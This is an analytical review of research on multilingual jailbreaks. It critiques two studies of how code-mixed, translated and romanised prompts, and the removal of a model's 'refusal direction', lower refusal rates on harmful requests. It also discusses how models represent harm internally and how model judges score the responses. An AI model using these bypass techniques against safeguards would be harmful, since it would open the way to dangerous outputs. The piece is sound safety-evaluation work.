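Ifebi and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere. Their model judge, *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), read the responses in English translation. WildGuard labels separately whether a request is harmful, whether a response is harmful and whether the model refused, but Ifebi and colleagues used only the refusal label. They counted every response that WildGuard did not classify as a refusal as a success, so the success rates below do not directly measure harmful content.

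### Mixing compared with full translation

For full translation, the success rate depends strongly on the tier. On Llama, it averages about 8% in Tier 1 and almost 80% in Tier 4. In Tier 3, it is 15% for Hindi on Llama, but 96% for Swahili on Qwen and 95% on Aya. Translationese usually succeeds more often than plain translation. It raises the rate for Hindi on Llama from 15% to 48%, and for Korean on Aya from 14% to 51%.

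Ifebi and colleagues describe the success rate of mixing as moderate to high in every tier, with a much shallower rise towards Tier 4. This is to be expected, since each mixed prompt is mostly English and the tier affects only a few words.

However, the paper's own classification suggests that "moderate to high" is too strong for the upper tiers. Ifebi and colleagues sort their results into refusing, mixed and complying "regimes" and report that Qwen is in the refusing regime in 88% of Tier 2. They seem to be counting combinations of language and method, because Tiers 2 and 3 each have four languages and four methods, and the percentages given for these tiers all correspond to sixteenths (88% is 14 of 16). If so, only two of Qwen's 16 combinations in Tier 2 fall outside the refusing regime. Four of the 16 involve mixing, one for each language, so Qwen must have refused most code-mixed requests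 in at least two of the four languages.

The paper also concludes from the regimes that safety breaks down abruptly between Tiers 2 and 3. But it doesn't define the cut-offs, and some of the labels are odd. For example, Aya is in the complying regime in 95% of Tier 4, yet its success rate for translated requests in that tier averages only about 35%.

In Tier 4 itself, mixing is clearly effective at preventing refusals.

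| Language | Aya, mixed | Llama, mixed | Llama, fully translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 62% | 82% | 100% |
| Zulu | 62% | 85% | 97% |

With Guaraní, mixing succeeded 42% of the time on Aya and 46% on Llama. The paper ranks the methods by average success rate and states that "code-switching dominates at Tier 4" on all three models. The table contradicts this for Llama in both languages, and with 385 requests per cell, chance can't explain a difference of 12 or 18 points. The average for the tier is unlikely to rescue the claim. Llama's three known rates for mixing add up to 213%, so for mixing to match an average of 80% over five languages, Scottish Gaelic and Javanese would have to average

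(5 × 80 − 213) ÷ 2 = 93.5%

The claim is probably right for Aya. Its translation average is about 35%, so by the same calculation, Scottish Gaelic and Javanese need to average only about 5% for it to hold. Which method prevents more refusals in low-resource languages therefore depends on the model. The figures support the abstract's weaker claim that mixing remains effective through the lowest tier.

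### Romanised text

In Tiers 1 and 2, the benchmark's highest rates come from romanised prompts in languages normally written in other scripts. Romanised Korean reached 98% on Aya and 99% on Llama, and romanised Chinese reached 97% on Llama. In Tier 3, romanised Hindi reached 99% on Llama, compared with 15% in Devanagari. Aswal and Jaiswal's rate of 34% for mixed romanised Hindi on Llama 3 8B is much lower, but they counted only responses that a judge considered harmful. The Chinese prompts are also hard to read, because they lack tone marks and have a space after every syllable.

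For languages already written in Latin letters, the rates drop to almost nothing, and Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability depends on the script. The low rates look more like a mistake in the experiment. Excluding the Romance languages that the program partly converted to Cyrillic, ten of the 18 languages, including Yoruba, use Latin letters, so romanisation can do little more than remove their accents and similar marks. Yet Qwen failed to refuse 75% of the translated Yoruba requests and 0% of the "romanised" ones. Perhaps the program sent some other text, such as the English original, but the paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

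Some of the differences from English are also impossible. Qwen's rate for romanised text is reportedly 38 points below the English baseline in Yoruba and 48 points below it in Russian. Since the Yoruba rate is 0%, the baseline would have to be 38%, which would make the Russian rate minus 10%. These errors don't directly affect the mixed prompts, but they are a reason to treat the transliteration results with caution.

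### The refusal direction

To explain these rates, Ifebi and colleagues use an idea that Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues developed in 2024 with English requests. At each layer, a model represents each token of a text as a list of several thousand numbers, called its activations. Arditi and colleagues compared the activations for harmful and harmless requests and found a single direction in the space of activations that largely controls refusal. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing the part of the activations along this direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones.

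The calculation is a difference of means:

refusal direction = mean activations for harmful requests − mean activations for harmless requests

Researchers calculate a direction for every layer and for several token positions at the end of the request, then keep the one whose removal reduces refusals most.

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the method to 14 languages. They translated harmful and harmless requests with Google Translate and, like Ifebi and colleagues, used WildGuard's refusal label. Removing the English direction made the models answer most harmful requests in all the languages. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, typically raising the share of answered requests to 90% or more. The directions for different languages are nearly parallel, which suggests that the models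 use the same mechanism to refuse in each language.

Yoruba was the exception among the 14 languages. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English. Adding the English direction reduced the rate for Gemma 2 9B from 58% to 28% in Yoruba and to zero in most other languages.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Without intervention, the model failed to refuse 25% of the Belarusian requests, 88% of the Bashkir ones and 92% of the Tajik ones. Removing the English direction raised all three rates above 97%. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English, and removing it made the model refuse more Bashkir requests. Ivanova concludes that only languages in which the model is at least partly safe yield a usable direction.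 This may be because, in a language in which the model rarely refuses, harmful and harmless requests differ mainly in topic, so their difference of means has little to do with refusal.

### A request that stays below the threshold

*Minionese* calculates the direction slightly differently, from English requests that the model refused and English requests that it answered:

r̂ = (mean of refused requests − mean of answered requests) ÷ length of this difference

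Dividing by the length gives a direction of length 1. The refusal signal of a new request is r̂ · h, where h stands for the request's activations. To calculate it, one multiplies each number in r̂ by the corresponding number in h and adds up the products. Ifebi and colleagues then treat refusal as a threshold rule:

the model refuses if r̂ · h > 0.95

A toy model with only two activations shows how a request can look harmful without triggering a refusal. Suppose the refused English requests average (1.4, 1.6) and the answered ones average (0.2, 0.0). The difference is (1.2, 1.6) and its length is √(1.44 + 2.56) = 2, so dividing the difference by its length gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

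| Request | Activations | Refusal signal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | (1.4, 1.6) | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 | Refusal |
| Harmless twin, English | (0.2, 0.0) | 0.12 + 0.00 = 0.12 | Answer |
| Harmful, another language | (1.4, 0.1) | 0.84 + 0.08 = 0.92 | Answer |
| Harmless twin, another language | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20 | Answer |

The first activation separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly in both languages. But in one of them, the second activation hardly responds, and the refusal signal reaches only 0.92, just below the threshold. Ifebi and colleagues call this subthreshold activation.

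The rule is the researchers' simplified description of the model, and its threshold is hard to justify. The paper sets it at 0.95 for every layer of every model without giving a reason. Along a refined version of the refusal direction, harmful and harmless English requests are 9.7 apart on Qwen, 6.1 on Aya and 2.8 on Llama. Unless the team rescaled the signals first, 0.95 is about a tenth of the gap on Qwen and a third of it on Llama. A better threshold would be based on each model's behaviour, for example the value that best separates the English requests it refuses from those it answers.

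### Failing to detect harm and failing to refuse

A model might answer a harmful request because it fails to recognize the harm, or because it recognizes the harm but does not refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* provides evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are distinct steps. Pushing a model's activations along a "harmfulness" direction made it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along a "refusal" direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the model judged the instruction harmful.

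To test for the first step, Ifebi and colleagues trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from their harmless twins using the model's activations. They measured each probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In Tiers 1 to 3, the AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards, even in languages in which the model often failed to refuse. For Yoruba and Zulu, it fell almost to chance in the late layers. Ifebi and colleagues infer that models usually detect harm in Tier 3 languages but fail to refuse, while in some Tier 4 languages they no longer detect it.

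The probe results are good evidence for the second half of this inference and weaker evidence for the first. Twins have the same structure and length but different words, such as "violence" in one and "peace" in the other. A probe trained separately for each language could learn which words tend to occur in the harmless twins, and a high AUC would then show only that the model distinguishes between the words. Aswal and Jaiswal trained probes on English and applied them to respelled Hindi, which is a harder test because the probes had to rely on something common to both kinds of text.

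Ifebi and colleagues also measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie. The silhouette score of a request compares its average distance a to requests of its own kind with its average distance b to requests of the other kind:

silhouette score = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

The score approaches 1 when the two groups are compact and far apart, and is near 0 when they overlap. In *Minionese*, the score is high in Tiers 1 and 2 and declines from Tier 3 onwards. Guaraní has the lowest scores, near or below 0 in every layer of all three models.

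Wang and colleagues had already proposed that harmful requests get through in other languages because of poor separation, but their own scores do not fit this explanation well. On Llama 3.1 8B, Yoruba scores higher than German (0.32 against 0.22), although the model failed to refuse 82.9% of the requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Ivanova found a more regular pattern on Qwen2.5 14B, with scores of 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian and less than 0.1 for Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir. Separation may well matter, but the score does not reliably predict refusal in a particular language.

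The third measurement in *Minionese* is the angle between the directions that represent harm in English and in another language. It is 40° to 65° for Tier 1 and 85° to 90° for Tier 4. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost at right angles, so an angle near 90° does not by itself show that the model represents harm in a completely different way. Where a probe performs at chance, its direction is essentially random, so the angle adds nothing to the probe result.

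Ifebi and colleagues classified most of the failures as "mixed", meaning that the harm and refusal signals were both weak. They found no case in which the harm signal was strong but the model did not refuse. This fits poorly with their conclusion that the main problem is that the model detects harm but does not act on it.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, make a stronger case for that conclusion in a different model, Sarvam-30B, which its developer built for English and Indian languages. They used 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests translated into five Indian languages. The harm directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of 0.90, so the model represented harm in much the same way in all six languages, but the signal was weaker in the Indian languages than in English. To strengthen it, they added the harm direction to the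 activations at every step while the model wrote its response. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests that it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size produced refusals for about 13% of the harmful requests.

### The explanation for mixed prompts

*Minionese* used fully translated requests for its probes, silhouette scores, angles and comparison of harm signals with refusal signals. Kompella and Mahajan, Wang and colleagues, and Ivanova also used only translated requests, so we can't tell from any of these measurements what happens inside a model given a mixed prompt.

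Ifebi and colleagues nevertheless suggest a separate explanation for mixing, which is that it disrupts how a model identifies the language of a text, regardless of how well the model represents the harm. They present this as a finding in the introduction and discussion, but in the appendix they call it a hypothesis and leave testing it to future work. Their only evidence is that success rates vary less between tiers for mixing than for translation, and the constant English frame could explain that equally well.

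The hypothesis may also be unnecessary for Yoruba and Zulu. If the probes can barely detect harm in a request written entirely in Yoruba, the model is unlikely to detect it in a few Yoruba words translated one by one. It would then answer because it missed the harm, whether or not the mixture confused it about the language. Guaraní complicates this account because it has the worst separation, yet mixing succeeds much less often with it than with Yoruba or Zulu.

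Researchers could test the hypothesis with a probe like the one Kompella and Mahajan trained to identify the language of a request from Sarvam-30B's activations. Its accuracy was 99.6% in the first layer it covered, 40% in the middle of the network and 96% at the end. Guessing would give 17%. Running such a probe on mixed prompts would show whether the activations lose information about the language, and whether this happens more often for the requests the model answers. A correlation would not establish the cause, so researchers would also have to replace the activations that carry the language with those from an English request and see whether the refusal returns.

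### Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters

The three models in *Minionese* are small and date from 2024, and Ifebi and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may differ in larger ones. Two studies of translated requests allow a partial check. Wang and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and Ivanova tested the 14-billion-parameter version with the same requests and judge. In English, the rate of non-refusals fell from 9.6% in the smaller model to 4.9% in the larger one, and in Yoruba it fell from 74.0% to 61.5%. The larger model is somewhat safer in both languages, but the gap between English and Yoruba is nearly as wide.

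A larger model also understands more, which could make its non-refusals more dangerous. In Anyanwu and colleagues' Yoruba tests, Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful responses nearly three times as often as Llama 3.1 8B, while Gemini 2.0 Flash refused more than half of the requests. The *Minionese* rates therefore can't be used to predict how a large commercial model would respond to a mixed request, since it could be more or less safe than they suggest.

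The idea of a single refusal direction may not hold for every larger model either. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing one direction stops refusals in the smaller Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more, which required removing several. Removing one direction was enough for Ivanova's Qwen2.5 14B and for the much larger models that Arditi and colleagues tested, so size alone can't explain the difference. But a threshold along one direction would poorly describe refusal in the larger Qwen3 models.

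### What a non-refusal can contain

How successes are counted affects how to interpret every rate in *Minionese*. Using the refusal label is understandable. Rao and colleagues report that human annotators agreed more on whether a model had refused (Fleiss' kappa was 0.72) than on whether a response was harmful (0.50). Ifebi and colleagues found that WildGuard's labels matched human judgements for every response in a random sample, though they don't give its size. That check supports the refusal labels, but not the use of non-refusals to measure unsafe compliance.

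In low-resource languages, the share of responses that aren't refusals can be much larger than the share that are harmful. Anyanwu and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0% for Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba, but only 11% of the responses in their sample were harmful. The *Minionese* rule would count this as a 100% success rate, which is what *Minionese* reports for the same model and language. The two studies used different requests, so the 11% can't be used to correct the *Minionese* figure, but it shows that a 100% success rate may include few harmful responses.

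*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found a similar gap in four languages, three of which (Scots Gaelic, Zulu and Guaraní) are also in Tier 4 of *Minionese*. Almost every request counted as a success when judged by the absence of refusal phrases, but hardly any did when a model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), the source of that scoring method, had already warned that counting non-refusals greatly overstates success, partly because the changes that get a request past a model's safety training also tend to make the answer worse.

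Ifebi and colleagues filter out incoherent responses. They find almost none and take this as proof that the successes are genuine safety failures. The filter removes responses that are very short, contain invalid characters or are in an unexpected language. It doesn't check whether a response answers the request, so a fluent translation of the request into English would pass.

Mixed prompts add a problem that full translation does not have. If a model can't read the Yoruba words in a mixed request, it is left with a harmless English sentence with a gap, such as a request for a letter to a specific group. The model may well fill the gap with something innocent and write a friendly letter. WildGuard would correctly label the letter as not a refusal, so the letter would count as a successful attack. Such answers probably make up some unknown part of Llama's 82% for Yoruba and 85% for Zulu.

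Comparing a model's responses to harmful requests and their twins is a good way to find out how large that part is. The model should give much the same answer to a request and its twin if it can't understand the translated words, and different answers if it can. Ifebi and colleagues generated responses to both but don't report this comparison. They could also apply WildGuard's harmful-response label to the responses they already have.

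Without such a check, we cannot tell whether mixing or full translation is more dangerous in Tier 4. Full translation prevents more refusals on Llama, but if the model rarely understands the request, few of its answers will help an attacker. Mixing leaves most of the request in clear English, so a model that knows the few translated words could give a complete answer. Judging the content of answers would not remove all the uncertainty. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that automatic judges were considerably less precise on ambiguous responses without a refusal, and a model that only half understands a mixed prompt is likely to give many such responses.

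The design also does not test whether it matters that the translated words are the harmful ones. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* points out that *Minionese* has no reversed condition, with the instruction in the other language and the harmful content in English. If that condition prevented as many refusals, the cause would be mixing languages rather than disguising the harmful words.

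## Translating the instruction or the harmful content

In October 2026, Yongxi Zhou, Junwei Yao, Wenbo Ye and Jiahui Ge published *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, which includes the reversed comparison missing from *Minionese*. They translated either the instruction or the harmful content of the same request and counted how often four models refused each version. This is the most tightly controlled experiment on mixed prompts so far, and its effects are smaller than in most earlier studies.

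### Nine versions of each request

Zhou's team divided each request into an instruction, which is what the assistant should produce, and the content it concerns. The words that join the two parts stay in English. Each part can be in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 versions. A harmless request would look like this in five of them:

| Instruction | Content | Request |
|---|---|---|
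| English | English | Write a guide on how to grow tomatoes and peppers on a small balcony. |
| Spanish | English | Escribe una guía on how to grow tomatoes and peppers on a small balcony. |
| English | Spanish | Write a guide on how to cultivar tomates y pimientos en un balcón pequeño. |
| Chinese | English | 写一份指南 on how to grow tomatoes and peppers on a small balcony. |
| English | Chinese | Write a guide on how to 在小阳台上种西红柿和辣椒. |

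In the other four versions, both parts are in Spanish, both are in Chinese, or there is one of each.

Three language models marked where each part began and ended, and the team accepted a boundary if at least two models agreed. Google's translation service translated each part separately, and a program inserted the translations into the English sentence. No language model reworded the requests, so they avoid some of the loss of meaning found in Yoo and colleagues' ten-language requests. However, few bilingual people would follow a Spanish instruction with "on how to". English is also the matrix language throughout, so the results may not apply to a mostly Hindi or Spanish sentence with English words in it.

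The requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, both English test sets, and 190 remained after several checks. The team first tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model, then added OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Mistral Small 4. All four ran with reasoning turned off, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026. Each model answered each version once.

Two model judges, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8 Flash, labelled every response for whether the model refused and, separately, whether the response gave useful help with the harmful request. The figures below use Claude's labels unless stated otherwise.

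### Comparing each request with itself

Some requests are more alarming than others, and a model may refuse one in every version and answer another in every version. Comparing versions of the same request removes this source of variation. Mistral refused 28 requests only when the instruction was in Spanish and 2 only when the content was in Spanish. It treated the other 160 the same way in both versions. The difference in refusal rate is therefore

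(28 − 2) ÷ 190 = 13.7 percentage points

A positive difference means that the model refused less often when the harmful content was in the other language than when the instruction was.

The McNemar test is the usual test for such data, and *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes several versions. Zhou's team used a version based only on the 30 requests with different outcomes. If it made no difference which part was in Spanish, each of these requests would be equally likely to fall on either side, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 28 to 2 would be less than one in a million.

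The table gives all eight comparisons. The last column is a 95% interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Model and language | Refused only with translated instruction | Refused only with translated content | Difference in points | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Spanish | 12 | 2 | 5.3 | 1.6 to 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Chinese | 13 | 3 | 5.3 | 1.1 to 9.5 |
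| DeepSeek, Spanish | 12 | 2 | 5.3 | 1.6 to 8.9 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2 | 3 | −0.5 | −2.6 to 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Spanish | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0 to 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Chinese | 4 | 1 | 1.6 | −0.5 to 4.2 |
| Mistral Small 4, Spanish | 28 | 2 | 13.7 | 8.4 to 18.9 |
| Mistral Small 4, Chinese | 18 | 13 | 2.6 | −3.2 to 8.4 |

Each difference of 5.3 points is a net change of only ten requests. Gemini's figures are based on 188 requests in Spanish and 187 in Chinese because the team treated its empty responses as missing. Counting them as non-refusals would have inflated Gemini's differences by 1.0 and 1.5 points.

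### Refusals and harmful answers

These differences are between two mixed versions, so they don't show whether either is worse than plain English. When the whole request was in English, Gemini refused 95.8% of the time, DeepSeek 97.4%, GPT-5.4-mini 99.5% and Mistral 88.4%. The next table compares English with six of the mixed versions. Each cell gives the refusal rate according to Qwen, then the rate of unsafe compliance according to Claude.

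| Translated part | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek | GPT-5.4-mini | Mistral Small 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 / 3.2% | 97.4 / 2.1% | 99.5 / 0.0% | 88.9 / 11.1% |
| Instruction in Spanish | 95.3 / 3.7% | 94.7 / 5.3% | 99.5 / 0.0% | 88.4 / 11.6% |
| Content in Spanish | 89.4 / 9.6% | 89.5 / 10.0% | 99.5 / 0.5% | 76.3 / 22.6% |
| Both in Spanish | 88.4 / 10.1% | 90.0 / 8.9% | 99.5 / 0.0% | 77.9 / 21.6% |
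| Instruction in Chinese | 93.2 / 5.3% | 95.8 / 3.7% | 98.9 / 0.0% | 81.6 / 18.9% |
| Content in Chinese | 88.2 / 9.1% | 96.3 / 3.7% | 98.9 / 1.1% | 79.5 / 19.5% |
| Both in Chinese | 87.3 / 11.1% | 94.2 / 5.8% | 98.4 / 0.0% | 75.8 / 23.7% |

Translating the instruction into Spanish had almost no effect on Mistral, but translating the harmful content lowered its refusal rate by about 13 points and doubled its rate of unsafe compliance. Translating both was no worse than translating the content alone. Banerjee and colleagues found that replacing only the most toxic words had much less effect than mixing the whole sentence, but they replaced a few single words, while here the whole harmful phrase was translated.

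Mistral refused less often when either part of the request was in Chinese, by about 7 points for the instruction and 9 for the content. These two drops nearly cancel out in the comparison, so Mistral's small difference in Chinese is not a sign of safety. GPT-5.4-mini's small differences do reflect stable behaviour, since it refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the requests in every version.

Using a third language made little difference to the refusal rate. As judged by Qwen, Mistral refused 74.7% of requests with a Chinese instruction and Spanish content, and 79.5% with a Spanish instruction and Chinese content. Both rates are close to those when only the content was in Chinese or Spanish.

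For Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral, harmful answers seem to have replaced most of the lost refusals. Mistral's refusal rate was 13.7 points lower with Spanish content than with a Spanish instruction, and its unsafe compliance was 11.1 points higher. Where the refusal rates of Gemini and DeepSeek differed by 5.3 points, their unsafe compliance differed by 3.7 to 5.9 points. In the ten-language experiment, by contrast, GPT-4o's refusals fell far more than its harmful answers rose. When prompts mixed only two or three well-known languages, the models evidently understood most of what they failed to refuse. This fits the hypothesis that safety training does not cover mixed text.

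The increases look larger as ratios. Gemini's unsafe compliance was 2.6 times as high with Spanish content as with a Spanish instruction, but the difference was only 5.9 points. Relative figures such as the 46.7% that Yoo and colleagues report are hard to interpret without the underlying rates.

A model can refuse less often without giving more harmful answers. In an earlier study with the same lead author, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent five models 370 harmful requests in English and again with some noun phrases in Chinese. Refusal rates changed by about 3 percentage points or less for four of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate fell from 71.4% to 63.2%, but its unsafe compliance also fell, from 14.9% to 6.5%. The study's 256-token limit on responses may partly explain this, because an answer that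 stops before the harmful details counts as neither a refusal nor unsafe compliance. While preparing the October study, the team found that even with 1,024 tokens, 10% of responses broke off early and the share varied between versions, so they raised the limit to 4,096 tokens.

### Why only the Mistral result survives

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there is no real effect. Researchers usually accept a result as significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which means a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing is going on. The risk grows with the number of tests. *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* gives the example of comparing twenty genes, one of which would appear significant by chance on average. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, calculates the risk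 of at least one false alarm in six independent tests:

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

Before collecting the main data, Zhou's team had settled on six tests of refusal. For both Gemini and DeepSeek, they tested the difference in Spanish, the difference in Chinese, and whether these two differences were themselves different. To keep the overall risk at 5%, they used Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five, and so on. The smallest belonged to the contrast between Spanish and Chinese on DeepSeek, and it passed easily. Next came Gemini's and DeepSeek's Spanish results, each with a p-value of 0.013:

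5 × 0.013 = 0.065

This is just above 0.05, so the result fails the significance test. Under Holm's method, every result with an equal or larger p-value then fails too, including Gemini's in Chinese.

The team corrected for twelve tests: the eight differences in the table above and the four contrasts between Spanish and Chinese. Of the eight differences, only Mistral's Spanish result remains significant, with a corrected p-value of about 0.00001.

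The Mistral result is exploratory. The team added Mistral and GPT-5.4-mini only after seeing the results for the first two models, and tested them on the same 190 requests. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a split of 28 to 2, but this is the most striking of eight results, and such results tend to shrink in repeat experiments. A new set of requests would be the best test of the size of the effect.

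The three differences of 5.3 points are borderline results, so it would be wrong to conclude that they are zero. Fagerland and colleagues show that the version of the McNemar test used here is too cautious. Even with 100 pairs, its false alarm rate was barely above 3% instead of the intended 5%. With the variant they recommend, the mid-p test, the corrected p-values for all three differences would be just under 0.04, enough to pass the six-test correction but not the twelve-test one. The two Spanish results also pass the six-test correction with Qwen's labels, and with Claude's labels for unsafe compliance.

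There is firmer evidence that translating the content lowers refusals at all. Averaged over the three languages of the instruction, Chinese content lowered Gemini's refusal rate by 8.3 points and Spanish content by 6.7, while Spanish content lowered DeepSeek's by 6.3. These effects remain statistically significant after correction for all 46 tests of refusal on the two models. Translating the instruction lowered the rate by only 1 to 2 points, and none of those effects is distinguishable from chance. It remains uncertain whether translating the content lowers refusals more than translating the instruction does for Gemini and DeepSeek.

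### Agreement between judges and people

The two judges, Claude and Qwen, gave Gemini's and DeepSeek's responses the same label about 98% of the time on refusal and 98% to 99% of the time on unsafe compliance. These percentages overstate the judges' reliability because most responses are plain refusals, which any judge can label. Cohen's kappa, which accounts for this, was 0.95 for refusal and 0.88 for unsafe compliance. For GPT-5.4-mini, the judges agreed on 99.2% of unsafe-compliance labels, but kappa was only 0.08. Claude marked 5 of its 2,691 responses as unsafe and Qwen marked 19, with just one in common.

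Switching judges changed the refusal differences in the main table by at most 0.6 points for Gemini and DeepSeek, and lowered Mistral's Spanish difference from 13.7 to 12.1 points. The main pattern therefore holds with either judge.

The team also had two people label 185 responses, five or six for each combination of model and version. Neither knew which model or version a response came from, or how the judges had labelled it. The team settled the few remaining disagreements and uncertain cases. The table gives the number of matching labels, with kappa in brackets.

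| Comparison | Refusal | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|
| One person and the other | 183 of 185 (0.95) | 182 of 183 (0.96) |
| Claude and the final human labels | 182 of 185 (0.92) | 178 of 185 (0.78) |
| Qwen and the final human labels | 183 of 185 (0.95) | 177 of 185 (0.76) |

The two people agreed about equally well on both questions, so the lower agreement on unsafe compliance seems to come from the judges. Claude marked 20 responses as unsafe, but only 14 of these were unsafe according to the human labels, and it missed one other unsafe response. Qwen made one more false alarm. The unsafe-compliance rates above are therefore probably somewhat too high. But the sample contains only 15 responses that people considered unsafe, far too few to tell whether false alarms are more common when the content is translated.

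In the August study, Zhou and colleagues checked their judge, an older Claude model, against a single person. They reported that agreement did not degrade outside English, but their figures suggest a slight decline. For unsafe compliance, kappa was 0.92 on English responses, 0.82 on Chinese and 0.81 on mixed ones, though the last two groups had only 55 responses each.

Other researchers have also found that judges disagree more about harm than about refusal. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three other judges matched the main judge on 94–95% of refusal labels but only 85–91% of compliance labels. The two sets of labels came from different responses, so the comparison is rough. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are better at recognising explicit harm, such as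 violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, found a much larger gap by giving the same 900 responses to eight judges. Depending on the judge, 38% to 61% of the responses counted as non-refusals and 1.0% to 24.8% as compliant. Small models caused most of the spread in compliance, because they tended to label harmful answers as evasive. On a second set of 900 responses, Llama 3.1 8B labelled none as compliant, yet agreed with the reference judge on 78% of the labels. Without the three smallest judges, the highest compliance rate was still two to three times the lowest on both sets. These responses came from English jailbreak prompts, but judges could differ just as widely on responses to code-mixed ones.

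### Comprehension and harmless requests

A model might refuse less often because it doesn't understand the translated part. To check this, Zhou's team asked Gemini in a separate test to identify the instruction and the content of each prompt, including the harmless and fully translated ones. Gemini identified both in 70.4% of the prompts. The team then repeated the comparison using only requests for which Gemini had understood both versions. The difference was 4.6 points in Spanish (130 requests) and 6.0 in Chinese (133 requests), close to the original 5.3. Misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to explain Gemini's result.

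The evidence is weaker because the team's selection of requests depended on the translation. Translating a request affects whether Gemini understands it, so the remaining requests may differ from the excluded ones in ways that also affect refusal. The team ran this test only on Gemini. For Mistral, which had the largest difference, the main evidence that it understood the requests is the rise in harmful answers.

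The team also built the nine versions for harmless requests from XSTest, which tests whether models refuse too much. If models also refused these less often when the content was translated, the effect would not be specific to harmful requests. The differences ranged from −8 to 6 points, and none was statistically significant. But with only 50 requests, a difference of 8 points is four requests, so this check can't show whether the effect is specific to harmful requests.

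### Role, length and harmful words

The content is usually longer than the instruction. In Chinese, the translated content averages 14.3 characters and the translated instruction 6.1, so translating the content puts more than twice as much of the request into Chinese. A model might refuse less often because more of the text is in another language. The content also contains the harmful words, so the design can't separate the possible effects of the translated part's role, length and harmfulness.

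The versions with both parts translated contain the most foreign text, yet in Spanish all four models refused them about as often as the versions with only the content translated. In Chinese, Mistral's refusal rate fell by another 4 points and DeepSeek's by 2. If the amount of foreign text were the main cause, the drop should be clearer, unless the effect levels off after the first phrase. Length also doesn't explain why DeepSeek reacted to Spanish content but hardly to Chinese content. A better test would use requests in which the instruction and the content are equally long, and could start with any such requests among the 190.

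Translation quality may also play a part. When the team translated the parts back into English, the instructions were closer to the original wording than the content was. They therefore split the requests by which part was closer to the original. All three differences of 5.3 points remained positive in both groups, but the groups in which the content was closer contained only 43 to 49 requests, too few to be conclusive.

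The team also translated each request in full but reports no comparison between the mixed requests and these translations. The study therefore can't show whether a mixed request is riskier than one entirely in Spanish or Chinese.

### The 110 requests that dropped out

The team originally sampled 300 harmful requests. The three models that marked the boundaries agreed sufficiently on 245 of them. Claude Haiku 5.5 then checked whether each version kept the meaning of the original and was readable. The team kept the 190 requests for which all nine versions passed.

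This rule keeps the comparisons fair, because every version contains the same requests, but it changed the mix of topics. It excluded all 45 copyright requests and 17 of the 20 on chemical and biological harm, which together make up more than half of the 110 exclusions. Some exclusions were clearly mistakes. Claude marked 24 copyright requests as having lost their original meaning even in the all-English version, which was identical to the original. For the chemical and biological requests, it often returned an empty reply, perhaps because of its own safeguards.

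The missing copyright requests may help explain why refusal rates are so high here. In the August study, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 80.0% of the English requests, compared with 95.8% here. Copyright requests made up 53 of the 370 requests in that study. If Gemini had refused none of those and 95.8% of the rest, its overall rate would have been 82%. This is only a rough calculation because the studies also used different judges and response limits.

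The loss of the chemical and biological requests is more serious. Only three remain, so the experiment can't show whether translating the content weakens refusals on a topic where a harmful answer could do exceptional damage.

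## Telling refusal from misunderstanding in African languages, Hindi and Romanian

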